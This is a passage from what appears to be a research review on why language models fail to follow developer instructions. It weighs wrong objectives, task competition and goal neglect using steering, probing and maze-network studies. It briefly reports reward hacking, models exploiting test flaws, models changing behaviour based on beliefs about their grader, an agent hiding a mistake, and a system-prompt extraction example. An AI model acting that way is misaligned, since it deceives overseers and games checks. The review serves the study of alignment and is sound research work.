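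Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that probes could predict the outcome of a conflict well from early layers of the same Llama-3.1-8B model. This held both for conflicts between system and user and for conflicts based on social cues, such as an instruction from a CEO against one from an intern. Probe accuracy rose sharply until about layer 10 of 32.

Zeng then measured how much each instruction contributed, through attention, to the score of the reply's first token. Zeng counted a conflict as detected if one instruction raised the score and the other lowered it. This happened in 26 per cent of conflicts between system and user, but in only 16 per cent of those between a majority and a minority opinion. In the detected conflicts, the system instruction apparently won only about 11 per cent of the time, while the majority's instruction won about 72 per cent of the time.

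Zeng concludes that the model detects conflicts between system and user instructions more often but does not settle them consistently. "Detects" may be too strong, because two instructions can shift a score in opposite directions without the model representing the disagreement. The result is good evidence of competing influences but weak evidence of a conflict monitor like the one in Botvinick's theory.

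### Three places where the process can fail

A model can fail to follow the right instruction for reasons other than choosing the wrong one. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide the process into three stages:

- *Instruction identification:* the model has to recover the relevant instructions from the prompt.
- *Conflict resolution:* it has to work out which instruction takes priority.
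- *Response realisation:* it has to write a reply that carries out that decision.

They used the model's written reasoning to assign each failure to the first stage that went wrong. For example, one system message contained a secret code and an instruction never to reveal it. The user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included the requirement to keep the code out of the reply, but the pseudocode contained it anyway, so this was a failure of response realisation.

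The most common type of failure varied. On formatting and similar rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly chose the wrong instruction when the two messages were adjacent. As Kariyappa and Suh inserted more unrelated conversation between them, it more often failed to mention the system instruction in its reasoning. On safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly at response realisation. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model computes, so these categories only roughly indicate the underlying cause.

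In another experiment, Gemma-4-31B's system instruction was to answer only in English, and the user asked for French. The model followed the system instruction 61.7 per cent of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. When the researchers separately asked the model whether the instructions conflicted, it answered correctly nearly every time. As in goal neglect, the model could still identify an instruction it was not following.

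Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two monitors. One runs a second copy of the model that checks the prompt for conflicts. If the copy finds a conflict, the software discards the main copy's reply, adds a warning to the prompt and starts again. The other checks a draft reply and has the model rewrite it if necessary. In three models, the better monitor reduced failures on formatting and similar rules by 81 to 99 per cent. This is close to the process in Botvinick's theory, except that software outside the model links detecting a conflict to changing behaviour.

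In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) applied the three categories to conflicts between whole tasks. Each message was an instruction to transform the other. In one example, the system message was an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message was an instruction to return the system message with upper and lower case swapped. The correct response was to put the user's message inside the tags without following it.

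Before extra training, six models gave exactly the right output between 9.7 and 55 per cent of the time. The researchers analysed the failures of nine models. In eight of them, response realisation was the largest category, accounting for 69 to 98 per cent of failures. The exception, Gemma4-12B, more often failed to identify the instructions.

These figures are a poor measure of how often models perform the wrong task, because they cover only replies that matched neither task's correct output. They exclude any reply that carried out the user's task perfectly. Some tasks were also difficult, such as converting every letter into a code word and every other character into a number, so a model could choose the right task and still make an ordinary mistake. To find signs of competition, a researcher would have to check whether the faulty replies contained parts of the user's task.

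Chen and colleagues also trained two models on 9,544 of these conflicts and tested them on four other benchmarks. The ratio of each model's performance with a conflict to its performance without one rose by 34.3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 in Gemma4-12B. Although the training tasks were artificial, the benefit extended to realistic conflicts, including malicious instructions in web pages and files.

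### Changing which instruction wins

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B to test whether the signals their probes found affect the reply. They used four pairs of instructions: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. They trained a probe on each pair at layer 12, averaged the four probe directions, and added the average to the activations while the model wrote.

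Compliance with the system rose from 0.132 to 0.530. These figures exclude broken text, which automatic checks can wrongly count as compliant. With one of the other directions, 98.3 per cent of the outputs were repetitive loops, yet the checks counted 27.6 per cent of all outputs as following the system.

At a slightly lower strength, the averaged direction raised compliance to 0.395, while the four separate directions produced between 0.11 and 0.26. A plausible reason for the difference is that averaging cancels what is specific to each pair, such as a tendency to produce brackets, and keeps what the pairs have in common. The weak results from the separate directions make it unlikely that a push of that strength in an arbitrary direction would have worked.

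Steering worked better in one version of each conflict than in the other. When the system asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, compliance with the system rose to 0.85. When the system asked for JSON and the user asked for plain English, as in the example of the developer's broken software, compliance stayed close to zero. Steering was similarly one-sided for conflicts over tense. If the steering direction meant "follow the system", it should have increased compliance whichever instruction the system gave.

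For these two pairs, steering may have discouraged JSON and the past tense, regardless of who asked for them. In support of this, one steered reply avoided the past tense by switching to the future, although the system had asked for the present. Steering in the opposite direction also produced more elaborate JSON. The results for lists and opening words are better evidence of a general signal, since steering worked regardless of which instruction came from the system.

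### Why the best-separating direction steered poorly

The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 0.156, and it caused refusals and repetition. Balp-Straffon and colleagues calculated this direction as

θ = Σ⁻¹(μ_system − μ_user)

Here μ_system and μ_user are the average activations before replies that obey the system and the user, respectively, and Σ describes how much the activations vary within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to small but consistent differences than to large but variable ones. This weighting helps predict which instruction the model will follow, but doesn't necessarily help change which one it follows.

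Suppose an activation consisted of only two independent numbers. The first differs by 2 between the outcomes, with a variance of 4 within each group. The second differs by only 0.2, with a variance of 0.01. The formula gives:

θ = (2/4, 0.2/0.01) = (0.5, 20)

The probe therefore relies almost entirely on the second number. If later layers choose the reply mainly by the first number, steering along this direction will be very inefficient. Moving the first number by 2 would also move the second by 80, which is 400 times the second number's usual difference between the outcomes. The text would probably become incoherent before the model changed its choice.

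This would explain the refusals and repetition, but the researchers did not establish which parts of the activation later layers use. They showed that their three methods of training a probe found very different directions. The cosine similarity between the best-separating direction and the simple difference between the averages was about 0.02 on average (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles).

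### Other ways to strengthen an instruction

Zeng's attempt at steering had a less clear result. In conflicts over a majority opinion, the model usually followed the majority. The steering vector was the difference between the average activation in those conflicts and the average in conflicts between system and user instructions. Zeng hoped that adding it would make the model obey the system instruction. The test used the question "What is the capital of China?", with one instruction requiring fewer than five words and the other more than thirty.

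The answers became shorter as the steering became stronger, whichever role the instruction to answer briefly came from. Zeng interprets this as a general increase in instruction-following, regardless of role. But the vector may have just made the model write less. When the instruction to answer briefly was in the system message, even a random vector of the same size shortened the reply at high strengths. A test with instructions unrelated to length would be more informative.

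Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, had more success by acting on the instructions' own tokens. An attention head produces a weighted sum:

output = Σₜ aₜ mₜ vₜ

The attention weight on position t is aₜ, the information from that position is vₜ, and mₜ is a multiplier that is normally 1. The researchers found the heads in which the user's instruction contributed more than the system's to the first token of the reply. In those heads, they set mₜ to 3.5 for the system's instruction and 0.25 for the user's.

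Compliance with the system message rose from below 18 per cent to between 70 and 92 per cent in three models. Adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised compliance to at most 32 per cent, and almost the same set of attention heads still favoured the user's instruction.

Reducing an instruction to a quarter of its strength is close to deleting it, and models nearly always follow an instruction when nothing conflicts with it. However, strengthening the system message alone raised compliance in Llama-3.1-8B from 6.8 to 42.5 per cent, so the relative strength of the two messages matters even when the user's message is intact.

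Zeng and colleagues also used the method against the usual ranking of social authority, making models less likely to obey a CEO by weakening the CEO's instruction and strengthening an intern's. The method can evidently favour either instruction, so its success doesn't show which one the model had learned to rank higher. A version that acted on whole messages also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6.

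### What steering can prove

Successful steering shows that a direction affects the outcome, but not that the same direction caused the unsteered model to fail. Suppose the system message asks for JSON, but the model favours prose by 2 units of log-probability, and steering adds 3 units in favour of JSON. The model will now reply in JSON, whatever caused its original preference. That preference might have come from a learned aim of pleasing the user, a prose task that was temporarily more active, or a poor representation of the system message.

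Evidence about what causes the failures has to come from ordinary runs. A researcher could keep the two instructions fixed, change only the user's question, and check whether the system signal was weaker before the replies that failed. Patching the signal from a successful run into a failed one would then test whether a signal of normal strength is enough to correct the failure. Most of the steering experiments used much cruder changes than this.

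*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured two competing signals before changing them, but in *world action models* rather than language models. World action models control a robot by predicting both how a scene will change and what the robot should do. They often repeat the action they learned for a familiar scene when instructed to do something else.

The researchers showed a model the same scene with two instructions, one for object A and one for object B, which the robot habitually chose. They assumed that the activations for each object were a sum of its appearance, a prior component P attached to the habitual object, and an instruction component I attached to the requested one:

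| Instruction | Activation for A | Activation for B |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | v_A + I | v_B + P |
| Take B | v_A | v_B + P + I |

Let Δ_A be the activation for A minus the activation for B when the instruction is to take A, and Δ_B the same difference when it is to take B. The appearance and the prior component are the same in both, so subtracting one from the other isolates the instruction component:

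I = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2

Ji and colleagues then changed each component separately in a model called OpenWAM. Strengthening the instruction component raised the success rate from 3.8 to 53.0 per cent, and redirecting the prior component towards the requested object raised it from 3.8 to 50.8 per cent. They conclude that the model represents the instruction, but too weakly to overcome the habit.

The evidence is stronger for the instruction component than for the prior. The average of Δ_A and Δ_B is (v_A − v_B) − P, which still contains the difference in appearance between the objects. Redirecting this combination may have led the robot to reach for the requested object by making that object look more like the habitual one. The strength of the intervention is also a concern, because the researchers added 32 times the original instruction component.

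They also trained models to make the instructed object easier for a linear probe to identify. At one layer of OpenWAM, the size of the instruction component rose from 3.4 to 14.1, while the combination containing the prior fell only from 26.1 to 22.9. The direction of each barely changed, so training seems to have strengthened an existing signal rather than created a new one. On a broader set of tasks, success rose from 5.1 to 65.1 per cent.

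The prior came from training. In a test with a real robot, the demonstrations showed only the red button being pressed, so they fit both "press the red button" and "press the requested button". The CoinRun levels had the same ambiguity. The interventions show that two signals influence the robot's choice, but the prior could still be part of an unintended objective.

### Recovery from steering

A model sometimes returns to its original task while steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects and strengthened a feature for an unrelated topic at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability but began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

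With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4 per cent of responses and improved it by restarting in 3.8 per cent of all responses. The other, smaller models each improved their answers this way in less than 1 per cent of responses. Without steering, the researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 trials. They counted only explicit restarts, so models may also have recovered in less obvious ways.

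To look for a cause of recovery, McKenzie and colleagues compared responses that matched their questions with the same responses paired with the wrong questions. They found 26 features in Llama-3.3-70B whose activity differed. Setting these features to zero reduced successful recovery from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, or from roughly 185 responses to 137 out of nearly 4,900. Removing random features of similar activity did not reduce it. The 26 features contribute to recovery, but most of it remains without them. About half of them were more active when a response matched its question, so the researchers don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

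Much of the detection seems to depend on reading the text. An unsteered model given the off-topic beginning of a steered response restarted 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. The unsteered model's corrections succeeded about 95 per cent of the time and the steered model's about half the time. A model can evidently notice that its answer has gone wrong without detecting the disturbance in its activations. This differs from Botvinick's theory, in which the monitor detects competing responses and doesn't have to wait for a mistake.

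Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored text that the model wrote under steering in three situations:

| Text before the scored part | Relevance score |
|---|---:|
| None | 8.7 |
| A relevant passage from an unsteered run | 30.4 |
| The model's own off-topic start and correction | 54.5 |

Relevant text helped, but the model did better after its own correction. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the correction may provide an especially useful context or activate other processes that resist the steering. Selection could also explain some of the difference, because they chose these 447 responses because the correction improved the answer, and did not select the continuations of the relevant passages this way.

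Instructing Llama-3.3-70B in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. Recovery makes steering experiments harder to interpret. If steering has no lasting effect on a reply, the direction may be irrelevant, or the model may have counteracted the steering.

### Several steering vectors at once

If steering vectors for different tasks or styles compete, adding two of them should weaken the effect of each. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested this with writing styles such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions and step-by-step structure. They extracted 36 vectors and combined them in several ways in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

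With two vectors, the average score for expressing each style fell by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, and one style often dominated. With four vectors, most methods produced, on average, either no sign of the requested styles or their opposites. The methods that kept the text most coherent with two vectors generally produced weaker versions of the styles.

The loss resembles competition, but some of it may come from how the researchers combined the vectors. One method took the average:

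h → h + (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂)/2

This gives each vector only half the strength it had alone, so its effect should be weaker even if the styles don't interfere. Applying the vectors at different layers kept them at full strength, and scores still fell by 27 points in Qwen and 19 in Llama. But the text became much less coherent, scoring below 50 out of 100 in both models. Two full-strength vectors may simply disturb the activations too much.

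Many of the styles are also compatible, since a text can be both formal and full of rhetorical questions. To test for competition, Subbiah and colleagues could compare compatible pairs with opposing ones, such as formal and informal, keeping the total size of the change the same. They would also need to try adding a second vector with no effect on style. If this vector weakened the first style as much as another style's vector did, the cause would be the size of the disturbance rather than a conflict between styles.

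## Whether competition can explain a failure without a wrong objective

Suppose steering did make the model reply in JSON, without damaging the text. A supporter of the competition account could then argue as follows:

1. The model represents the developer's instruction to answer in JSON.
2. It can produce valid JSON.
3. A second task, replying in prose, is active at the same time.
4. Shifting the balance towards JSON restores the right reply.
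5. The failure therefore lies in how the model selects between tasks, and not in its objective.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow. A shop assistant who ignores the manager's rules to please customers may understand the rules, be able to follow them, and do so under enough pressure, but still have the wrong aim. At best, the premises rule out rival explanations such as inability and make competition more plausible.

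### How well the premises hold for language models

A model that can describe an instruction doesn't necessarily represent it in a form that can affect the reply. In Kariyappa and Suh's experiment, Gemma-4-31B nearly always recognised the conflict between English and French when asked about it separately, but that question drew the model's attention to the conflict in a way the original prompt didn't. Li and colleagues found that probes could identify a task from many activations that could not make a model do that task elsewhere. If the developer's JSON instruction is present only in this weaker form, it provides little competition, and the failure looks more like goal neglect.

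There is better evidence that models have the ability to follow the instructions, since the models in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' benchmark nearly always followed an instruction when no other instruction conflicted with it. But this shows only that they can follow each instruction alone. Writing JSON may be harder when the prompt also includes a request for prose, and this may cause some of the faulty replies.

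The weakest premise is that a second task is active. Parris and colleagues argued that learned links between letters and sounds could explain Stroop interference without a competing task set, and a similar objection applies to language models. Most questions in ordinary text are answered in ordinary sentences, so a model may begin its answer with "The" because it learned that pattern, without representing "reply in prose" as a task.

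A simple sum helps to separate the possibilities. Let m be the log-odds of a prose reply over a JSON reply:

m = a + u − d

In m = a + u − d, a is the pull towards prose from the question alone, u is the effect of the user's request for prose, and d is the effect of the developer's request for JSON. If a is 4 and d is 3, the model will probably reply in prose even if the user never asks for it, and habit explains the failure. If a is 2, u is 1.5 and d is 3, m is −1 without the user's request and 0.5 with it, so the request changes the likely reply from JSON to prose.

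The high compliance with single instructions suggests that the second case is more typical, because habit alone seldom prevented compliance. Even then, u might come from an association, where the words "plain English" make ordinary sentences more likely without activating anything as general as a task. A researcher could test this with a less habitual request, such as one for French, by copying an activation from the conflicting prompt into a prompt on a different subject. If the model then answered the new question in French, the activation would carry more than a link to particular words.

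As for shifting the balance, steering has restored the right reply in some conflicts, but not in the JSON case.

### A maze with two destinations

Researchers have tested similar premises in a network that is a standard example of goal misgeneralization. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. When they trained the network that later researchers studied most, the cheese was always in the five-by-five-square area at the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the corner instead.

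*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so a fixed goal of reaching the corner cannot explain its behaviour. Its choice depended partly on the maze, and three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted it with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to the cheese, as if seeing the cheese nearby drew the mouse more strongly towards it.

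The network represents the intended goal. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels, each a grid of activations, track the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice, mostly through the cheese position they encode.

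Restoring the right behaviour was harder. The researchers tested two vectors that could cause the failure but not correct it. The first, a "cheese vector", was the difference between the network's activations on a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The second was a vector for the corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so.

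Changing a single activation out of 32,768 worked better and often drew the mouse to a place the researchers had chosen. But moving the cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. This fits *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also supervised the maze study, proposed as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes "shards" as influences on decisions that form through reward and become active in particular contexts. For example, if someone finds a friend's smile rewarding, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. In similar situations later, the resulting shard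 favours spending time with friends.

Shard theory, applied to neural networks, lies between the wrong-objective and competition accounts. On this theory, training gives a network several motivations, some unintended, and context affects which prevails. If the maze network has one shard for the cheese and another for the corner, its failure involves both goal selection and a wrong objective, because one of the competing goals is wrong. Competition can therefore explain a failure without a wrong objective only if none of the competing tasks is an unintended aim. Replying in prose meets this condition because it is a legitimate task that the developer happened to rule out.

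But the maze network may not represent the corner as a goal. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, found channels near its output that seem to mean "go up" or "go right". In mazes like those from training, a high value in the "go right" channel at a fork reliably meant the cheese was to the right. When the cheese was outside its usual area and the value was high, the mouse still went right 98 per cent of the time, but the cheese was to the right only 33 per cent of the time. The two sets of mazes also differed in how far the fork was from the cheese, which could explain some of the difference in results.

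On this evidence, the channel could be tracking the cheese unreliably rather than tracking the corner. In training, signs that the cheese was to the right nearly always coincided with signs that the corner was to the right, so the network could learn to respond to either. Strong learned associations could produce the mouse's behaviour even if the network had no representation of a second destination.

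The researcher also set the "go up" channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52 per cent of the mazes, up from 40 per cent. The channel evidently contributes to the failure, but going up is rarely useful in these mazes, so silencing the channel should help whether it represents a goal or a bad habit. The study suggests that many such components each favour a direction and that the last layers add up their effects. Actions can compete in this way without any competition between goals.

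### Whether training set the balance

The main objection to the argument is that, even if two legitimate tasks do compete, training also shapes how the model chooses between them. Suppose a model follows the user in nine out of ten conflicts with the developer. Training may have taught it to favor the user's task, in which case the supposed fault in selection is a learned preference for users. It seems odd to attribute such a consistent pattern to competition alone and say that nothing is wrong with the model's objective.

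*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the objection more precise. It describes a model's decisions as the result of many *cognitive patterns*, computations that affect its actions, sometimes only in certain contexts. A pattern's influence is how much the actions would have differed without it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the balance between patterns, as in Barzdukas and colleagues' mixture of policies.

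In a framework that *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) takes from work on reinforcement learning, rewarding a behaviour makes a model more skilled at it and also strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations the model might act on in that context. If graders liked clear prose, training on their scores could improve the model's prose but also make the model less likely to follow a conflicting request for JSON.

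Even a model that seems to choose inconsistently may do so because something favoured inconsistency. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies an evolutionary model to many copies of one agent, such as the deployed instances of a model family. All the copies follow the same policy and face the same conditions in each generation, but they can take different actions. Suppose that humans reward one action, the task action, in a proportion p of generations and a rival action in the rest. In the simplest case, each rewarded copy leaves k copies and the others leave none. If a proportion f of the copies take the task action, the average growth rate is:

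G = ln k + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The population grows fastest when f, the fraction of copies that take the task action, equals p, the probability that humans reward it. If humans reward the task action 80 per cent of the time, growth is fastest when a fifth of the copies take the other action. If every copy took the task action, the population would die out the first time humans rewarded the other one. Someone who saw a single copy take the unrewarded action might blame a fault in how it chose between tasks, even though evolution favoured the mixture.

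Ordinary reinforcement learning usually has a different effect, because it scores replies separately. The expected reward is then pf + (1 − p)(1 − f), and if p is more than half, this is highest at f = 1. The example shows that pressure on a whole population can produce a mixture, but not that this happened to current language models.

Supporters of the competition explanation can reply that a learned fault need not serve any aim. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, models usually followed the first of two conflicting instructions in the same message. Training presumably produced this tendency, but it is hard to name an aim it serves. Similarly, a person can learn through practice to regularly type "teh" for "the", although the error has no apparent purpose.

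The reply depends on the difference between an aim and a tendency. *The behavioral selection model* defines a motivation as a pattern that favours whatever actions the model believes will lead to a particular outcome. If a model has such a motivation, changing its beliefs about the consequences of its actions should change what it does. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 did behave differently when they changed what it believed about its grader. A mere tendency to favour the first instruction should stay the same whatever the model believes will follow from obeying it.

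However, this distinction is one of degree, because the same work counts very small motivations, such as the motivation to close an open bracket. It can also describe rote habits as motivations that concern the action itself instead of its consequences. Under a definition this broad, every learned tendency is an objective, so the wrong-objective account becomes true by definition and predicts nothing new.

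It also matters whether training included the conflict. If graders saw replies to conflicting instructions and preferred the ones that followed the user, they trained the model to favour users. If such conflicts never came up, the balance between developer and user is a by-product of training on other things. Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures might eventually help to distinguish these cases. For now, a steady preference for users across many kinds of conflict supports the objection, while a preference that depends on word order supports the reply.

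### Two levels of explanation

The two accounts might also both be true, because an objective describes what a system's behaviour tends towards, while competition describes how the system produces that behaviour. For example, a chess program can play to win by comparing the scores of thousands of positions.

Some researchers use words such as "goal" and "motivation" in this way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses "goal" broadly for goal-directed behaviour, so it can describe the mouse as pursuing the corner without claiming that any part of the network represents a corner. *The behavioral selection model* likewise treats motivations as a way to predict a model's outputs from its inputs, and does not claim that anything inside the model has the form of a motivation or a belief.

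On this view, there is nothing to dispute if both descriptions predict the same behaviour everywhere. Suppose the model does the user's task in every conflict, whatever the format, wording or order, and still does so when it learns something new about the consequences. "The model aims to satisfy the user" and "the user's task always wins" would then both summarise the same behaviour. A developer might find one more useful for deciding what to change, but no observation of the model's behaviour could show that only one was right.

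*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises that different motivations can produce nearly identical behaviour in training and very different behaviour after deployment. For example, if a model exploits flaws in its tests because it seeks reward, a more capable version may find new and creative ways to get reward. A model that exploits the same flaws only out of habits suited to its training is much less likely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently.

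A small change to the JSON case would have a similar effect. Suppose the researcher adds to the system prompt that the user sees only the text in a JSON field called "explanation", and that the software discards everything else. A model that aims to give users what they ask for should put its plain English in that field, because otherwise the user will see nothing. If the model fails only because the prose task overrides the JSON task, it may well write ordinary prose again. The researcher would have to check separately that the model understands what the software does, since a model that doesn't could also write ordinary prose while trying to please the user.

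Training may also gradually replace a system's many local tendencies with a general aim. *The behavioral selection model* adds that this may not happen when developers use only a few kinds of reward, because a separate motivation for each may be enough.

### Several goals and no reliable way to rank them

Shard theory traces competing motivations to past rewards. An agent built on a language model can also get goals from other sources. It may pick up patterns of goal-directed behaviour from human texts in pretraining, and further aims from later training. Its instructions give it tasks, and its own written reasoning may add intermediate goals, such as hiding a mistake to finish the job. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, a new belief can change how it interprets an old goal.

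This makes it less likely that one account explains every failure. In the JSON case, the habit of writing prose could come from pretraining, a tendency to please users from reinforcement learning, and the two requests from the prompt. Deleting the user's request is a useful test, but it can't separate the accounts by itself, because it would both remove a competing task and leave an aim of satisfying the user's last request with nothing to act on.

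One proposed remedy is to make agents better at noticing when their reasoning departs from their main goals. Kariyappa and Suh's monitors do something similar from outside the model. But better reasoning would not necessarily lead an agent to the intended goal, because an agent with two conflicting goals still needs some basis for deciding which to keep. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that reflection could become the main source of an AI system's motivations, which the paper's account of training leaves out.

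In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) argues that language models lack a robust ability to detect and rationally resolve conflicts between norms. Developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but on Millière's view, training for these norms produces only shallow dispositions to follow them. When two norms conflict, the more strongly activated disposition determines the reply, whereas people can deliberate about which norm matters more in the circumstances.

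This is close to the competition account because it does not require an unintended aim. But it also attributes the failure to training, which did not give the model an ability it needed. A model without this ability would remain unreliable whenever its norms conflict, even if each disposition worked perfectly when no other norm was at stake.

Some models identify conflicts well when asked, and Chen and colleagues' training made models handle them better. Neither result refutes Millière, because models don't always act on the conflicts they identify, and a stronger disposition to obey the system message would raise scores without any deliberation. The instruction hierarchy also determines which instruction wins, but no fixed order between honesty and helpfulness holds in every case. A harder test would therefore use conflicts in which the right choice depends on the circumstances and check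 whether the model's choices change for the right reasons.

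## What each account predicts when an instruction is not followed

A developer whose model replies in prose instead of JSON can change one thing, run the prompt again and see whether the failure goes away, but usually can't examine the model's activations or training data. Researchers with more access can also steer the model or change what it believes about its grader.

The table lists seven such changes and what to expect from each if the cause is a wrong objective, competition between tasks, or goal neglect. A *competing cue* is anything in the prompt that favours another task, such as the user's request for plain English.

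| Change | Wrong objective | Competition | Goal neglect | Predictions that coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the competing cue | Failure continues, unless the aim depends on the cue | Failure mostly stops | Failure continues, because the model does what it usually does | Wrong objective and neglect |
| Restate the instruction near the end | Little change | Fewer failures | Far fewer failures | Competition and neglect |
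| Sample repeatedly | Steady or varied errors that serve one aim | Steady or varied errors | Steady or varied errors | All three, unless the errors have an identifiable aim |
| Allow more reasoning | Failure continues, perhaps more skilfully | Usually fewer failures | Fewer failures, if the reasoning mentions the instruction | Competition and neglect |
| Strengthen the instruction internally | Fewer failures, if the push is strong enough | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | All three |
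| Try a new setting with the same incentive | Failure returns | Failure returns only with a competing cue | Failure returns only if the instruction is easy to lose | Competition and neglect |
| Change the model's belief about who grades it | Failure changes, if the aim concerns the grader | Little change | Little change | Competition and neglect |

Removing the competing request is the best way to distinguish competition from neglect. If the model has lost track of the developer's instruction, it will probably write prose even when the user asks a question without requesting prose. If the two requests compete, the model should follow whichever one remains. But this test can't distinguish competition from an aim of satisfying the user's last request.

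A reminder can also be misleading, because a model that aims to please its grader may take the repetition as a sign that the grader cares about JSON.

More reasoning seems to help only a little. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave models 600 queries from businesses' use of AI assistants, with instructions on things like format and tone. Turning on the "thinking" mode of Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, reduced the violations counted by another language model from 1,202 to 1,094, or 9 per cent. These totals don't show whether the model overlooked the instructions it still violated or considered them and did something else, so they don't support one explanation over the other.

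The strongest evidence that a model has the wrong objective comes from changing the incentive, as in the experiments that changed what o3 believed about its grader. But if the model's behavior stays the same after such a change, that only rules out objectives that concern the grader.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

Repeated sampling is the cheapest of these tests, and *The Hot Mess of AI* relies on it. Hägele and colleagues measure what they call *error-incoherence*, the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

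incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The calculation is easiest for a test that a model either passes or fails. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, and p is the proportion of failures, then:

bias² = p²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = p² + p(1 − p) = p

incoherence = p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p

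The study scored programming tasks this way, treating each automatic test of the code as a pass or a failure and combining the results. For multiple-choice questions, it used the probabilities that a model gave to the options:

bias² = −log f̄(right answer)

variance = average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here f is the set of probabilities from one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average over all the attempts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

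Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. Questions that took more reasoning produced more incoherent errors, but they were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were again more incoherent, although about as accurate on average. Programming tasks showed the same pattern when an agent took more actions than usual.

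Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be partly a sign that the model is having trouble, rather than the cause of it.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors became less incoherent on the easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear.

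In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They suggest that larger networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Incoherence can rise simply because a model gets better, which is one objection to the measure. Suppose a model used to fail a test nine times in ten and now fails once in ten. Its variance is still 0.09, but its bias² has fallen from 0.81 to 0.01, so its incoherence has risen from 0.1 to 0.9. The effect of model size on hard questions may partly reflect this. Better accuracy doesn't explain the difference between long and short attempts at the same question, because their accuracy was similar.

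A more serious limitation is that the tasks gave models little reason to pursue a wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = departure from the training objective + the training objective's departure from the intended one

Hägele and colleagues believe that the second part of the error was negligible in their tasks, so their study provides little evidence about cases like the circling boat, where the reward itself was wrong. They worry that in such cases this part would dominate the error as models improve. In a shorter account of the work, they conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified training goals becomes relatively more important.

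The measure is also hard to apply to questions without a right answer. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time. For such open-ended safety questions, they measured how much the answers varied in meaning, but answers with different meanings can still serve the same aim.

Bias alone doesn't prove that a model has the wrong objective, since a strong habit can produce equally consistent errors. Variance doesn't prove that goals are competing either. Suppose an agent has learned the unintended aim of finishing early. It has to write two parts of a program, each with its own test, and on every run it skips one at random. Each test then fails half the time, so the incoherence is 0.5, even though the agent pursues the same aim on every run. A researcher would have to look at what the errors have in common to notice this.

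### One instruction under four conditions

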